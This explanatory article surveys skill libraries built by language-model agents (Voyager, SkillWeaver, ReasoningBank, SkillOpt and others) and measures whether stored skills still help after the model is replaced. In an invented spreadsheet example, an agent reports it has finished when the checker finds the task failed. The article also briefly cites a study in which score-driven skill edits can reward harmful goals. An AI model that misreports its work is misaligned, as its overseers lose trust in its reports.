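# Skill libraries built by language-model agents and what happens to them when the model is replaced

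## What a skill library is and what changes when the model is replaced

A skill library is a collection of stored procedures that an agent built on a language model can look up and apply to later tasks. The procedures may be programs, written instructions or folders that hold both. They are kept in files outside the model, so a library can stay in use after its owner replaces the model with a newer one. An early example comes from Voyager (2023), an agent that played the game Minecraft and saved the programs that worked. By 2026 the largest public collection held on the order of 100,000 entries, according to *Beyond Gain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), and a single entry could serve several models at once.

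When a model is replaced, the skill files remain, and the practical question is whether the new model does better with them than without them. A more general question is whether skills are heritable, meaning whether the differences between good and poor skills under the old model reappear under the new one.

### The model, its harness and its skills

A language model takes in text and produces a continuation. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. A model by itself can only produce text, so to act on files or websites it needs a harness, the software that supplies tools, manages what text the model sees and runs the loop of actions. The model and harness together form the agent. *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in the same way.

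*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) describes the usual course of a coding task. The agent searches the code, opens files, runs tests, makes edits and tests again. Every step adds commands, outputs and error messages that take up space in the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take in at once. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, with its observations, actions and outcome.

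Unless someone saves part of that record, the next attempt starts without it. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a coding agent that has fixed the same type of bug a hundred times and still treats the next one as new. A skill is meant to prevent this repeated work. *SoK* defines a skill as having four parts: a condition for when it applies, a procedure, a condition for stopping, and an interface through which an agent or another program can call it. A tool performs one fixed operation, a plan serves only one task, and a memory of past events records what happened rather than how to act. Many things that people call skills lack one of the four parts. Written instructions, for example, often don't state when to stop. It is therefore more useful to define a skill loosely, as a stored procedure that an agent can retrieve and apply to later tasks.

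Replacing a model means loading a different set of weights. What the old model learned in training goes with its weights, but the skill library it built stays on disk. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) distinguishes knowledge in a model's parameters from skills as external artifacts, which give an agent new abilities without retraining.

What lasts is only the text or the code, though. Whether it is still useful depends on the model that reads it, and the two roles need separate names. The author model wrote the skill, or produced the trajectories from which someone extracted it. The reader model uses it. Before an upgrade one model may fill both roles; afterwards the author is the old model and the reader is the new one. (Many skills have a human author, and then only the reader changes.)

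### One procedure in three forms

Suppose that a shop exports its sales as a table, with a date, an amount and a type in each row, and that an agent has to total the sales by month. Two things can go wrong. The dates run day/month/year, and refunds appear as positive amounts that the agent must subtract. An agent that has worked this out once could store the result as code:

```python
import csv
from collections import defaultdict

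def monthly_totals(path):
    totals = defaultdict(float)
    with open(path, newline="") as f:
        for row in csv.DictReader(f):
            day, month, year = row["date"].split("/")
            amount = float(row["amount"])
            if row["type"] == "refund":
                amount = -amount
            totals[f"{year}-{month}"] += amount
    return dict(totals)
```

It could also store the lesson in words:

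> To total the shop's sales by month, read the dates as day/month/year. Refund rows hold positive amounts, so subtract them. Before reporting, check that the monthly totals add up to the net total of the whole file.

The packaged form, which Anthropic introduced in October 2025 under the name Agent Skills, can hold both. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires a folder with a file called SKILL.md, which opens with a name and a description, and allows scripts and reference files beside it:

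```
monthly-sales/
├── SKILL.md
└── scripts/
    └── monthly_totals.py
```

Here SKILL.md might read:

```
---
name: monthly-sales
description: Totals the shop's sales export by month. Use for
  questions about monthly revenue.
---
Run scripts/monthly_totals.py on the export file.
The script subtracts refunds, which the export lists as positive.
Check that the monthly totals add up to the net total of the file.
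```

Replacing the model affects each of these forms differently. The function returns the same totals whichever model calls it, as long as the model calls it at the right moment and on the right file. A model has to turn the written lesson into actions, so the lesson's effect can vary more from model to model. The package has some of both properties.

The effect of an upgrade depends on a skill's content as well as its form. Grouping rows by month is general programming knowledge, and a stronger model may need no help with it. The refund rule is a fact about one shop, so if nothing in the file reveals it, even a more capable model cannot work it out. An upgrade may therefore make the grouping part of this skill redundant while the refund rule remains essential.

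### New model, new harness or changed world

Skills can also stop working for reasons unrelated to new weights. An upgrade in the strict sense replaces only the reader model, not the harness or the outside world. In practice all three often change together, which makes it hard to know what caused a rise or fall in the score.

Changing the harness alone can make a large difference. Lewis compared two configurations of one harness, using the same weights and the same 169 coding tasks. The first kept the whole conversation in the model's context window. The second shortened old tool output as the window filled and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. With a window of 20,480 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), the first configuration produced 43 complete solutions and the second produced 72. With a far larger window their results were close, so much of the benefit seems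 to have come from relieving a shortage of space.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a still larger difference on a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% in a harness where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% in a harness that preserves its internal reasoning state between requests and condenses long conversations. A gap this large could easily be mistaken for a difference between two generations of model.

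Changing the harness does not always produce such jumps. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested seven models in three widely used coding harnesses and also reran the same combinations unchanged. On 45 hard tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as a plain rerun. But some pairings differed more, and one harness trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another. The harness can therefore still affect the result of a transfer experiment, even if it makes little difference on average.

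Changes in the outside world can spoil a skill for every model that reads it. If the shop's next export lists refunds as negative amounts, the function above will subtract a negative number and so add the refund back in. It will raise no error, and the old model would get the same wrong totals as the new one. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) calls this problem "silent staleness" when it follows a software release, meaning that the skill still loads but its guidance describes the previous version. In the study, each of 105 releases from 57 software projects invalidated part of the skill set for the version before (a median of 92 lines). The researchers selected those releases, so the result does not show how often an ordinary release breaks a skill.

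*Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a change of model can be confounded with a change of harness. Its test of transfer between "agent frameworks" takes skills derived from GPT-5.3-Codex in the Codex harness and gives them to Gemini 3.1 Pro in the Gemini CLI harness. Because the model and the harness both change, the comparison cannot separate their effects. The study also included an unplanned upgrade. GPT-5.3-Codex became unavailable before the last set of experiments, so the team used GPT-5.4 instead and chose not to compare absolute scores from before and after the switch.

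### What can happen to a skill after an upgrade

In the simplest outcome, the new model still does better with the skill than without it, though the margin may differ from the old model's.

A skill may instead fail visibly. For example, the new model might pass the sales function a folder when the function expects a file. Python then stops with an error message, which is added to the trajectory, where the agent or its owner can see it and repair the problem.

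Harm is harder to deal with when nobody notices it. The run finishes and the output looks plausible, but the model would have done better without the skill. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 125 confirmed cases in which an agent failed a task with one skill loaded and passed it with no skill or a similar one. Clearly irrelevant skills rarely caused the failure. In 86 cases, the agent got a required part of the task wrong or left it out while following a skill. All the runs used one model, so they are not direct evidence about replacing the model. They do show why someone also has to run the task without the skill before blaming it for a failure.

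*Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (Zhan, Ma and Haddadi, 2026) hints that the same skill can help one model and hinder another. Gemma4:31b completed all 36 permitted tasks with only the task and tool descriptions, but 33 of 36 with the full skill, while GPT-5.6-sol gained almost 17 percentage points from the full skills. Three failures are weak evidence that the full skill hindered Gemma, but the variation across the study's four models was larger than chance would readily explain.

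A skill may also become unnecessary because the model can already supply its content without seeing it. The model is then usually said to have internalized the skill. Keeping such a skill can waste tokens. Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that loading a skill's main text raised the number of tokens in an agent's run by 50% on average. Retirement means withdrawing a skill from a library, either for all models or for one.

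Test scores can make a skill look unnecessary when it is still needed. Zhan and colleagues describe a skill for streaming video from a living-room camera. The skill explains the commands and requires the residents' consent. A better model may already know the commands, in which case deleting the explanation won't change its scores. If the residents have consented in every test, deleting the consent rule won't change the scores either, because the tests never exercise it, but the new model will still need the rule to know whom to ask.

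Finally, someone may rewrite the skill, often using the new model. This can follow any of the other outcomes, and it does not necessarily repair the skill. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) tested two sets of skills, one rewritten for 30 rounds by GPT-5.6-Luna and the other by GPT-6.1-Sol, with each model using both sets. With one run per task, all four combinations scored below the original skills, by 6.0 points on average.

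### Measuring what a skill adds

To tell these outcomes apart we need two scores for the same model on the same tasks in the same harness. The unaided score, U, is the score without the skill. The aided score, A, is the score with it. The gain is the difference:

Gain = A − U

The gain is positive if the skill helps and negative if it hurts. The score may be the share of tasks the model passes or a finer measure. Wang, Yao and colleagues ran their main test model three times in each condition and averaged the share of checklist items it satisfied, counting only items that call for information in the skill.

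For a skill that has moved to a new reader there is a further comparison to make, with a skill made for that reader. Retained gain is the ratio of the two gains:

Retained gain = (A with the transferred skill − U) / (A with a skill made for the reader − U)

A value of 100% means the old skill works as well for the new model as one made for it. The ratio is undefined if the denominator is zero and varies widely if it is small.

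The gain from a skill can be misleading on its own. In an invented example, an old model scores 30 out of 100 on a set of tasks without a skill and 70 with it, a gain of 40 points. The owner then installs a new model, and the gain drops to 5 points. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| Reader model | U | A | Gain | Gain from a skill made for this model | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
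| Old model (also the author) | 30 | 70 | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| New model that no longer needs the skill | 90 | 95 | 5 | 6 | 83% |
| New model that cannot use the skill | 30 | 35 | 5 | 45 | 11% |

The old skill adds 5 points in both the middle and bottom rows, but the new model's unaided score differs. In the middle row, the model scores 90 without a skill, so no skill could add more than 10 points, and a fresh one adds only 6. Almost nothing is wrong with the old skill; the model has internalized most of what it teaches, and the owner can consider retiring it. In the bottom row, the new model is as weak on these tasks as the old one was, and the skill that helped the old model now helps little. Wang, Yao and colleagues call a skill uncovered when the model fails its task both with it and without it. A replacement would add 45 points in this row, so the sensible response is to repair the skill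 or write a new one.

Retained gain also separates them, but less reliably. If the fresh skill in the middle row had added 8 points instead of 6, the ratio would have dropped from 83% to about 63%. A two-point difference is well within ordinary noise. Liu and Han cite a study in which scores from ten runs of one unchanged setup differed by up to 6 points on a standard set of coding tasks. A 5-point gain measured from a single run in each condition may therefore be noise.

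This ambiguity also occurs in real libraries. Wang, Yao and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation of 49 public skills for software engineering, in which 39 produced no gain in the pass rate. For 24 of the 39, the agent passed every task with or without the skill. For the other 15, it failed some tasks and its pass rate was the same either way, which the evaluators attributed to deeper gaps in the model's ability. A rule that retires every skill with zero gain would remove all 39, including the 15 whose tasks the model still could not do reliably.

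## Voyager and other libraries of executable code

A stored function does the same thing whichever model calls it, so a library of code might seem the kind most likely to survive a change of model. Voyager built such a library in Minecraft. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) published its prompts and sample skills in *VOYAGER*, which show where a new model could and could not make a difference. The paper's scores are out of date because they describe the 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Later libraries, including two from 2025 that store functions for using websites, share Voyager's basic design.

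### How Voyager adds a skill

Minecraft has no fixed goal. Players gather materials and craft tools, and better tools let them gather better materials, from wood through stone and iron to diamond. Voyager controls a character, or bot, through Mineflayer, a JavaScript programming interface. Voyager receives text listing the bot's inventory, health, position and surroundings, rather than an image of the screen.

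Each cycle starts with the automatic curriculum, which prompts GPT-4 to propose the next task, one that is new and not too hard. The prompt includes the bot's current state and the tasks it has completed or failed. GPT-4 might tell a bot with an empty inventory to get a wood log.

Voyager then uses a second prompt to have GPT-4 write a JavaScript function that performs the task. The prompt includes basic functions that the researchers wrote, such as `mineBlock` and `craftItem`, and the five skills from the library that seem most relevant. It also includes instructions to write reusable code that checks whether the bot has the required items before using them.

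The harness then runs the function in the game and adds the results to the next prompt. This feedback consists of messages from the game, such as one that the bot needs two more planks to make a stick, and programming errors. In one published example, GPT-4 wrote a function to craft an acacia axe, which produced an error because no such item existed. The next version crafted a wooden axe.

Code can run without an error and still fail at the task, so a third prompt has GPT-4 act as a critic. It compares the task with the bot's state after the code runs, then either accepts the result or suggests a correction. After four unsuccessful rounds, the curriculum proposes a different task.

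When the critic accepts the result, Voyager saves the function. GPT-3.5 writes a short description of it, and a separate model converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. To find skills for a later task, GPT-3.5 drafts a general suggestion for solving it. Voyager combines the suggestion with feedback from the game and retrieves the five skills whose descriptions have embeddings closest to that of the combined text. In a test on 309 samples, the top five included the right skill 96.5% of the time.

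### One function from first attempt to reuse

Worked examples in Voyager's prompts illustrate how one function, `craftWoodenPickaxe`, is written, corrected and stored. Suppose the next task in the curriculum is to craft a wooden pickaxe. After the first attempt, the bot has a crafting table, six planks and four sticks, but no pickaxe. The critic rejects the attempt and advises crafting a pickaxe from three planks and two sticks. GPT-4 revises the code, and once the pickaxe appears in the inventory, Voyager stores the function.

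Later the curriculum asks for cobblestone, which the bot can only mine with a pickaxe. If retrieval returns `craftWoodenPickaxe`, GPT-4 can call it inside the new function. In outline, with some helper functions abbreviated, the result looks like this:

```javascript
async function mineCobblestone(bot) {
  if (!has(bot, "wooden_pickaxe"))
    await craftWoodenPickaxe(bot);    // a skill stored earlier
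  await equip(bot, "wooden_pickaxe");
  await exploreUntil(bot, DOWNWARD, 60, () => findNearby(bot, "stone"));
  await mineBlock(bot, "stone", 8);   // a basic function
}
```

A function that makes stone tools can in turn call `mineCobblestone`. This reuse saves work, but it makes skills depend on one another. If someone deletes `craftWoodenPickaxe`, `mineCobblestone` will fail whenever the bot has no pickaxe.

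The critic judges only the current run, so a stored function may still contain mistakes. One published skill, `craftWoodenPlanks`, appears to have such a mistake. It looks for a log in the inventory and, if there is none, sends the bot to fetch one. It never checks the inventory again, so it then tries to craft planks of an undefined type. A run that starts with a log in the inventory never reaches the faulty step. A new model using the library would inherit this bug.

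Some of the functions are also narrower than the prompt specified. `smeltFiveRawIron` always smelts five pieces of iron and burns coal. To smelt seven pieces, a model has to write a new function or call a more basic one.

### What the 2023 experiments tested

Wang, Xie and colleagues gave each agent three runs of 160 prompting iterations. Voyager found 63 different items, about 3.3 times as many as the best of the other agents. (The abstract of the journal version of *Voyager* gives 3.1.)

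Removing the skill library made little difference at first. Voyager reached wooden tools after 6 iterations with the library and 7 without it, and stone tools after 11 with it and 9 without. Iron tools took 21 iterations with the library and 29 without. Only one run reached diamond tools, and it was one of the three with the library. That is weak evidence, but discovery of new items also tended to level off late in the runs without a library. This fits the idea that stored functions matter more as tasks depend more on earlier ones.

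Removing the critic reduced the number of items by 73%. Because the critic also decides which functions enter the library, some of that loss may come from storing bad ones. The experiment did not separate this from the other effects of moving on from tasks too early.

In another test, GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4 for writing code, while GPT-4 continued to propose tasks and act as critic. The original system found 5.7 times as many items as this version. The test shows a large difference in how well the two models write skills. It provides little evidence of how well they use existing skills, because the paper reports no run in which GPT-3.5 received a library that GPT-4 had built.

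The test most similar to reusing a library after it has been moved put the bot in a new world with an empty inventory. The bot had up to 50 iterations for each of four tasks it had not attempted before. AutoGPT, a tool that splits a goal into subgoals and works through them, attempted the same tasks with and without Voyager's library. The table gives the average number of iterations, with successes out of three attempts in brackets.

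| Agent | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager with its library | 19 (3/3) | 18 (3/3) | 21 (3/3) | 18 (3/3) |
| Voyager without the library | 36 (2/3) | 30 (3/3) | 27 (3/3) | 26 (3/3) |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 39 (1/3) | 30 (1/3) | none (0/3) | 30 (2/3) |
| AutoGPT without the library | none (0/3) | none (0/3) | none (0/3) | none (0/3) |

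Voyager succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts without the library, so the library could hardly improve its success rate, but it saved between 6 and 17 iterations per task. With the library, AutoGPT went from no successes to four out of 12. It still did much worse than Voyager without any library, which suggests that the rest of Voyager's harness contributed more to success on these tasks than the stored functions did.

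The AutoGPT test changed the agent but apparently not the model. The researchers rebuilt AutoGPT for Minecraft and used GPT-4 to break tasks into subgoals, and they mention no different model for writing its code. The result is therefore evidence that a skill library can move between harnesses, but it doesn't show what happens to the library when the model is upgraded.

Most of the paper's experiments used the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and a rerun with the June version performed about the same. Here too, the paper doesn't report giving the June version the library built by the March version.

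Smyth and Suglia (2025), in *VoyagerVision*, had less success when they reran Voyager with GPT-4o, changing the prompts as little as possible. The GPT-4o version needed 11, 19 and 25 iterations to make wooden, stone and iron pickaxes, compared with 6, 11 and 21 for the original, and one of its three runs failed to make an iron pickaxe within the limit of 30. The critic also answered in a format that the harness could not read until the researchers added an explicit instruction. They suspect that the original prompts suited GPT-4 better. It is hard to be sure from three runs, and they report no transfer of an old library, but the case shows how a newer model can do worse in a harness written for its predecessor, even before anyone tests the old skills.

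### SkillWeaver and Agent Skill Induction

*SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) tested one model's functions with a weaker model. The system explores a website, proposes short tasks and practises them. When an attempt is judged successful using a separate prompt, the model turns it into a Python function that operates the browser, then tests and debugs the function. GPT-4o built a library for each site this way over 160 iterations.

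On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on simulated websites, the functions raised GPT-4o's success rate from 22.6% to 29.8%. With the same agent design, they raised the smaller GPT-4o-mini's rate from 9.2% to 14.1%. Because only the model changed, this is a cleaner test of transfer than the one with AutoGPT.

The functions raised GPT-4o's score by 7.2 percentage points and GPT-4o-mini's by 4.9, so they helped the model that wrote them more. The abstract emphasises GPT-4o-mini's relative improvement of up to 54% (the results table gives 45%), which is large because its starting score was very low. Even with the functions, GPT-4o-mini, the weaker model, scored well below GPT-4o without them. Retained gain cannot be calculated because nobody measured how much GPT-4o-mini would have gained from functions made for it.

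Most upgrades also go the other way, from a weaker model to a stronger one. A later section covers SKILL-DISCO, which concerns transfer in that direction.

Agent Skill Induction applies a stricter test before it saves a function. In *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025), the model writes functions based on a task it seems to have solved, then rewrites its earlier actions to call those functions. The harness cuts any actions after the last call, because the old final answer could make a broken function look successful, and runs the task again. The system keeps a function only if the rerun calls it, every call to a function changes the web page, and an evaluator model judges the task solved. Only 15.6% of induction attempts passed.

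With Claude 3.5 Sonnet in every role, the success rate on WebArena was 32.7% without skills, 36.3% with skills stored as text and 40.4% with skills stored as functions. Most of the advantage of functions over text seems to have come from testing the skills, and relatively little from being able to run them. In a further comparison on the shopping site, unverified text skills scored 32.6%, verified functions rewritten as text scored 39.0%, and verified functions that the agent could execute scored 40.1%.

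### Which parts depend on the model

Using a code skill involves several steps before the function runs, and a change of model can affect each of them differently.

Skill retrieval in Voyager depends on GPT-3.5 and the embedding model, so an owner could replace GPT-4 without affecting retrieval. Replacing the embedding model would mean recalculating the embedding of every stored description, because embeddings from different models are not generally comparable.

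The reader model then has to choose from the functions it has been shown, and a function it never calls adds nothing to its score, even if the code works. SkillWeaver had a function that could find hamburger recipes, but the model failed to use it when asked to save one.

Many functions also need arguments, the values they work on. In another SkillWeaver failure, the model picked the right recipe search but entered "chocolate chip, -nuts" when the site needed "chocolate chip without nuts", so the search returned nothing. Voyager largely avoids this problem because its prompt specifies functions whose only argument is the bot itself, but this makes the functions narrow, like the one that always smelts five pieces of iron.

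Composition, or combining stored functions into larger ones, also depends on the model. For example, SkillWeaver produced a function that closes a pop-up and then calls two other functions to filter search results. A stronger model might find combinations the old one missed, or it might ignore the library and write everything again.

The function body does not depend on the reader model, but it does depend on the software underneath. MineDojo's code repository for Voyager requires Node.js, the program that runs the JavaScript, and several Mineflayer packages. If a new release renamed a Mineflayer function, every skill that called the old name would fail. Voyager's prompt limits this risk by telling GPT-4 to use `mineBlock` instead of the Mineflayer command for digging. A maintainer could then repair `mineBlock` once, and the skills built on it would work again. (Skills made stale by software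 releases are the subject of a later section.)

Functions for websites can be more fragile. SkillWeaver's function for identifying pills opens one address on Drugs.com, clicks a link labelled "Agree and Continue" and finds the search button by its technical name in the page. A redesign could break any of these steps. The function also includes a log of earlier uses, including one that failed because several buttons matched "Search". The log is text, so it can help a new model only if that model uses it.

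Wang, Gandhi and colleagues kept the model the same but moved the skills' code from WebArena's simulated shop to the website of the retailer Target. `search_product` still worked, but `sort_by_listings` did not, because it selected an option from a drop-down menu and Target opens a sidebar instead. The agent usually recognised that the old function no longer fitted and rarely tried to call it.

The code suggests why `search_product` worked better on new websites than `sort_by_listings`. `search_product` takes the search box's identifier as an argument, so the model can read the current page and supply the right one. `sort_by_listings` has the menu hard-coded in its body. Moving such details into the arguments makes a function less likely to break on a new website, but gives the model using it more to get right.

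## Methods that turn an agent's experience into written procedures

A written lesson is harder to check than a stored function, which a harness can run again, because the lesson has no effect until a model reads it and acts on it. Most methods for producing such lessons collect trajectories, judge which ones succeeded, extract lessons, merge them with existing entries, and retrieve the relevant ones for later tasks. Some also test a lesson before keeping it. The text that a new model inherits depends on both the model that made the attempts and the model that wrote the lessons.

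### From two attempts to one lesson

In an invented example, an agent has to put a shop's total sales for March into one cell of a spreadsheet file, which it edits from Python without opening a spreadsheet program. It first writes the formula `=SUM(C2:C90)` into the cell, saves the file and reports that it has finished. A spreadsheet program would calculate the formula on opening the file, but the checker reads the stored value and finds none, so the attempt fails. On the same task for April, the agent adds up the amounts in Python, writes the total into the cell and reopens the file to confirm that it is there, and this attempt passes.

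The pipeline next uses the checker to determine which of the two trajectories succeeded, because the agent claimed success in both. Where no checker exists, a model can judge the attempt, as Voyager's critic does, though its verdict may be wrong.

Next, a model extracts a lesson from each trajectory. The prompts used by Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, ask what to avoid after a failure and what to repeat after a success, with at most three patterns per trajectory. The March and April attempts might produce these two:

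A written procedure can include a mistake to avoid, such as relying on Python to calculate the formulas it writes. Python does not calculate them, so a program that reads the cell finds no value. The procedure can also include steps to repeat, which in this case are to calculate the result in Python, write the number into the cell and reopen the file to check it.

Both concern the same problem, so a model can merge them into one entry:

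> When editing a spreadsheet file from Python, write final values unless the task asks for formulas. Python does not calculate formulas. Reopen the file afterwards and check the cells you changed.

The model added the exception for tasks that ask for formulas from its own general knowledge, not from either attempt. Even a short lesson can therefore mix evidence from the attempts with information the model already had.

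The harness can retrieve the entry by similarity for later spreadsheet tasks, as Voyager retrieves functions. The owner can also measure how much the entry improves performance on other spreadsheet tasks and keep it only if it helps, though many methods skip this test.

### How the methods differ

ExpeL and Agent Workflow Memory, both published in 2024, established much of this pattern. ExpeL compares failed and successful attempts and keeps a list of general lessons in plain language. Agent Workflow Memory extracts reusable sequences of steps, called workflows, from successful attempts at using websites. *Memp* (Fang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compares both with its own method on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. GPT-4o did best with Memp, followed by Agent Workflow Memory, ExpeL and no memory.

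ReasoningBank (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also learns from failures, without needing a checker. A model judges each attempt, then writes several short entries, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the lesson itself. On WebArena's shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a success rate of 46.5% with entries from successes alone and 49.7% with entries from failures as well. Adding failures to Agent Workflow Memory lowered the success rate from 44.4% to 42.2%, probably because that method had no separate way to treat a failed sequence of steps as a warning.

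The judge was right 72.7% of the time when checked against the true outcomes. Its errors seem to have done little harm, since simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90% led to similar success rates.

Methods also differ in how they merge new lessons with old ones. ReasoningBank adds new entries. Fang and colleagues compared this approach with two others, one that keeps only entries from successful attempts and one that revises an entry when using it leads to failure. Revision worked best. By the last group of tasks, it scored 0.7 points higher than the next-best approach and needed 14 fewer steps.

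A model that repeatedly rewrites a long text tends to shorten it and lose details. To avoid this, Agentic Context Engineering (2025) stores lessons as separate items, and each update adds or changes only particular items.

*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) makes the final test compulsory. It works on a single document that the harness always includes in the prompt, so there is no retrieval step. It divides the available tasks into three sets. The target model, whose performance the document is meant to improve, attempts a batch from the training set using the current version. A separate optimizer model studies the successes and failures and proposes additions, deletions and replacements. It ranks these edits and applies only a limited number, so that one step cannot rewrite the whole document.

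The target model then attempts the second set of tasks with the edited document. If its average score is higher than with the current version, the system keeps the edit. Otherwise the system rejects the edit and shows the optimizer what failed, so that it can avoid proposing the same edit again soon. The final score comes from the third set, which is kept out of these decisions because, when many edits are tried on the same second set, some will probably pass by luck.

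With GPT-5.5 and no agent harness, the final documents raised scores by an average of 23.5 points across six benchmarks. On spreadsheet tasks, the score rose from 41.8 to 80.7, compared with 72.9 for a skill written by a person and 43.2 for one that a model wrote in a single pass. The final documents were 300 to 2,000 tokens long and contained only one to four accepted edits.

This kind of test can keep only edits that the score rewards. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) notes that if the score counts success at a harmful goal, an edit that helps the agent reach that goal will pass. Other recent methods test edits differently. *Prompt2Skill* (2026) gives the old and new versions the same fresh batch of tasks and counts the tasks that only one version solves. *TeleTune* (2026) scores edits on stored records, without running the agent in a live environment.

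SkillOpt tests every edit with one target model, which is the more important limit for an owner who plans to change models. Yang and colleagues report that a spreadsheet skill developed with GPT-5.4 improved every smaller GPT model they tried, but owners usually upgrade from a weaker model to a stronger one.

### Memp's test of moving a memory

Fang and colleagues also gave a weaker model, Qwen2.5-14B, a memory that the stronger GPT-4o had generated. On TravelPlanner, a benchmark of trip-planning tasks, the memory raised the weaker model's completion rate by 5% and saved 1.6 steps per task on average. They report similar gains on ALFWorld.

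This shows that written procedures can help a model that did not write them. As with SkillWeaver, the retained gain is unknown, because Qwen2.5-14B was never given a memory it had written itself.

In the same paper, memory lowered some scores on TravelPlanner, which grades plans separately on common sense and on hard constraints, the firm requirements in the request. The results table shows that GPT-4o met fewer hard constraints with every form of memory than with none, and its score fell from 12.9% to between 5.5% and 9.8%, although the paper's text describes every form as better than none. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score also fell, from 33.1% to about 30%. With stored example trajectories from the training set, Qwen2.5-72B's score rose from 7.3% to 12.7%. The examples appear to have been the same for all three models, which would mean that the same memory helped the model with the lowest unaided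 score and hurt the other two.

### Are lessons better than the raw record?

Extracting a lesson shortens the record and is supposed to make it more general, but it can also remove information the next task needs. Several studies have compared lessons with the trajectories they came from, and the results conflict.

*SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question with a benchmark of 180 tasks in 30 families. The tasks in each family share an underlying procedure, such as resolving version conflicts between software packages. An agent learns from three tasks in a family. After each one, a separate call to the model can write or revise a skill using a summary of the trajectory and feedback from the checker. The library is then frozen, and the agent faces three harder tasks. One hides the need for the skill inside a broader request, one offers a tempting shortcut that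 gives a wrong result, and one requires several skills together.

The team tested ten model configurations in three harnesses. When the model revised its skills only after failures, eight of the ten configurations did worse than with no skills, and the average success rate on the harder tasks was 2.6 points lower. Revising after every attempt produced an average gain of 0.4 points. Summaries of the original trajectories did better than either.

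The table shows these averages alongside results from Memp and ReasoningBank. The raw-record figure for ReasoningBank comes from Synapse, an earlier method that retrieves complete successful trajectories.

| Study and tasks | Model | No memory | Raw records | Extracted lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memp, ALFWorld test tasks | GPT-4o | 42.1% | 74.3% | 56.4% |
| ReasoningBank, WebArena | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 42.1% | 48.8% |
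| SkillEvolBench, harder tasks | Average of ten configurations | 34.7% | 37.6% | 32.1% (revised after failures), 35.1% (revised after every attempt) |

Part of the disagreement may come from how similar the old and new tasks were. Household tasks in ALFWorld are so alike that a complete example of one almost solves another. Giving GPT-4o both the example and the lesson worked best, at 77.9%. ReasoningBank also had the advantage of learning from failures, which Synapse does not use.

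The differences in SkillEvolBench are also small. Each configuration was tested on 90 harder tasks, so a difference of 2.6 points is a little over two tasks. The raw summaries came from the same family as the new task, whereas an agent with skills had a library covering several families. Some of the advantage of raw records may therefore come from their being more relevant to the task.

Testing a skill library only on the tasks it was learned from can make it seem better than it is. With skills from its own experience, Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 38.9% to 48.9% when it repeated the tasks it had learned from, but fell from 37.8% to 32.2% on the harder tasks.

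Storing more material did not solve the problem. In a further test, the researchers required every revision to add or update a supporting file, such as a script or reference document. The libraries grew, but agents using self-generated skills scored an average of 1.1 points lower than agents without skills.

### How far generated skills fall short

*SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares generated skills with skills written by people. The benchmark has 20 tasks, such as filling in court forms and analysing financial data, with 100 variants in total. Six models wrote skills using four methods, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted the tasks with each set. Using the same model for every attempt makes it easier to attribute differences in the results to the skills.

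Sonnet passed 10.2% of the variants without skills and 74.5% with the human-written ones. The best generated set reached 38.8%, closing about 45% of that gap. The benchmark uses tasks selected to be hard without a skill and solvable with the human-written one, so the size of the gap partly reflects this selection.

The generated skills did about as well on the other variants as on the one the author had seen, so they weren't narrowly fitted to it. A more common fault was that they left out part of the procedure. They also consisted almost entirely of instructions, while about a third of the human-written skills included scripts.

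Experience alone didn't reliably improve the written procedures. When Sonnet reviewed its own attempts at office tasks over four rounds, its accuracy rose after the first revision and then fell sharply. Its accuracy rose steadily when a teacher model with access to the human-written skills answered its questions. Repeated revision needs some outside information about what went wrong. This fits the losses that GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-6.1-Sol caused when they rewrote skills for 30 rounds without feedback.

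Even so, attempting the task before writing the skill seems to matter. Lei and colleagues note that skills agents wrote before trying the task gave little benefit on average in SkillsBench, a benchmark covered in the next section.

### Do strong models make good extractors?

To test whether the best available model should write the skill library, Huang and colleagues separated the model that extracts a skill from the model that uses it. Six models attempted training tasks in five domains, including household tasks, spreadsheets and coding. Five of them then served as extractors, and each wrote a single skill from each model's trajectories. Finally, all six models attempted new tasks, each with the skills made from its own trajectories.

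About 75% of the 150 combinations of extractor, reader and domain showed a gain, and about 25% showed a loss. Losses were most common on the household tasks, at 47%, and least common in spreadsheets and coding, at 13% each.

The strongest models did not extract the most useful skills. GPT-5.4 had the highest unaided score on spreadsheets, but its skills produced the smallest average gain there, 1.7 points. Skills from the much lighter Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite produced the largest, 5.9 points. Averaging the study's figures across all five domains gives a gain of about 3.1 points for both Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-mini, compared with 2.1 for GPT-5.4 and 1.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

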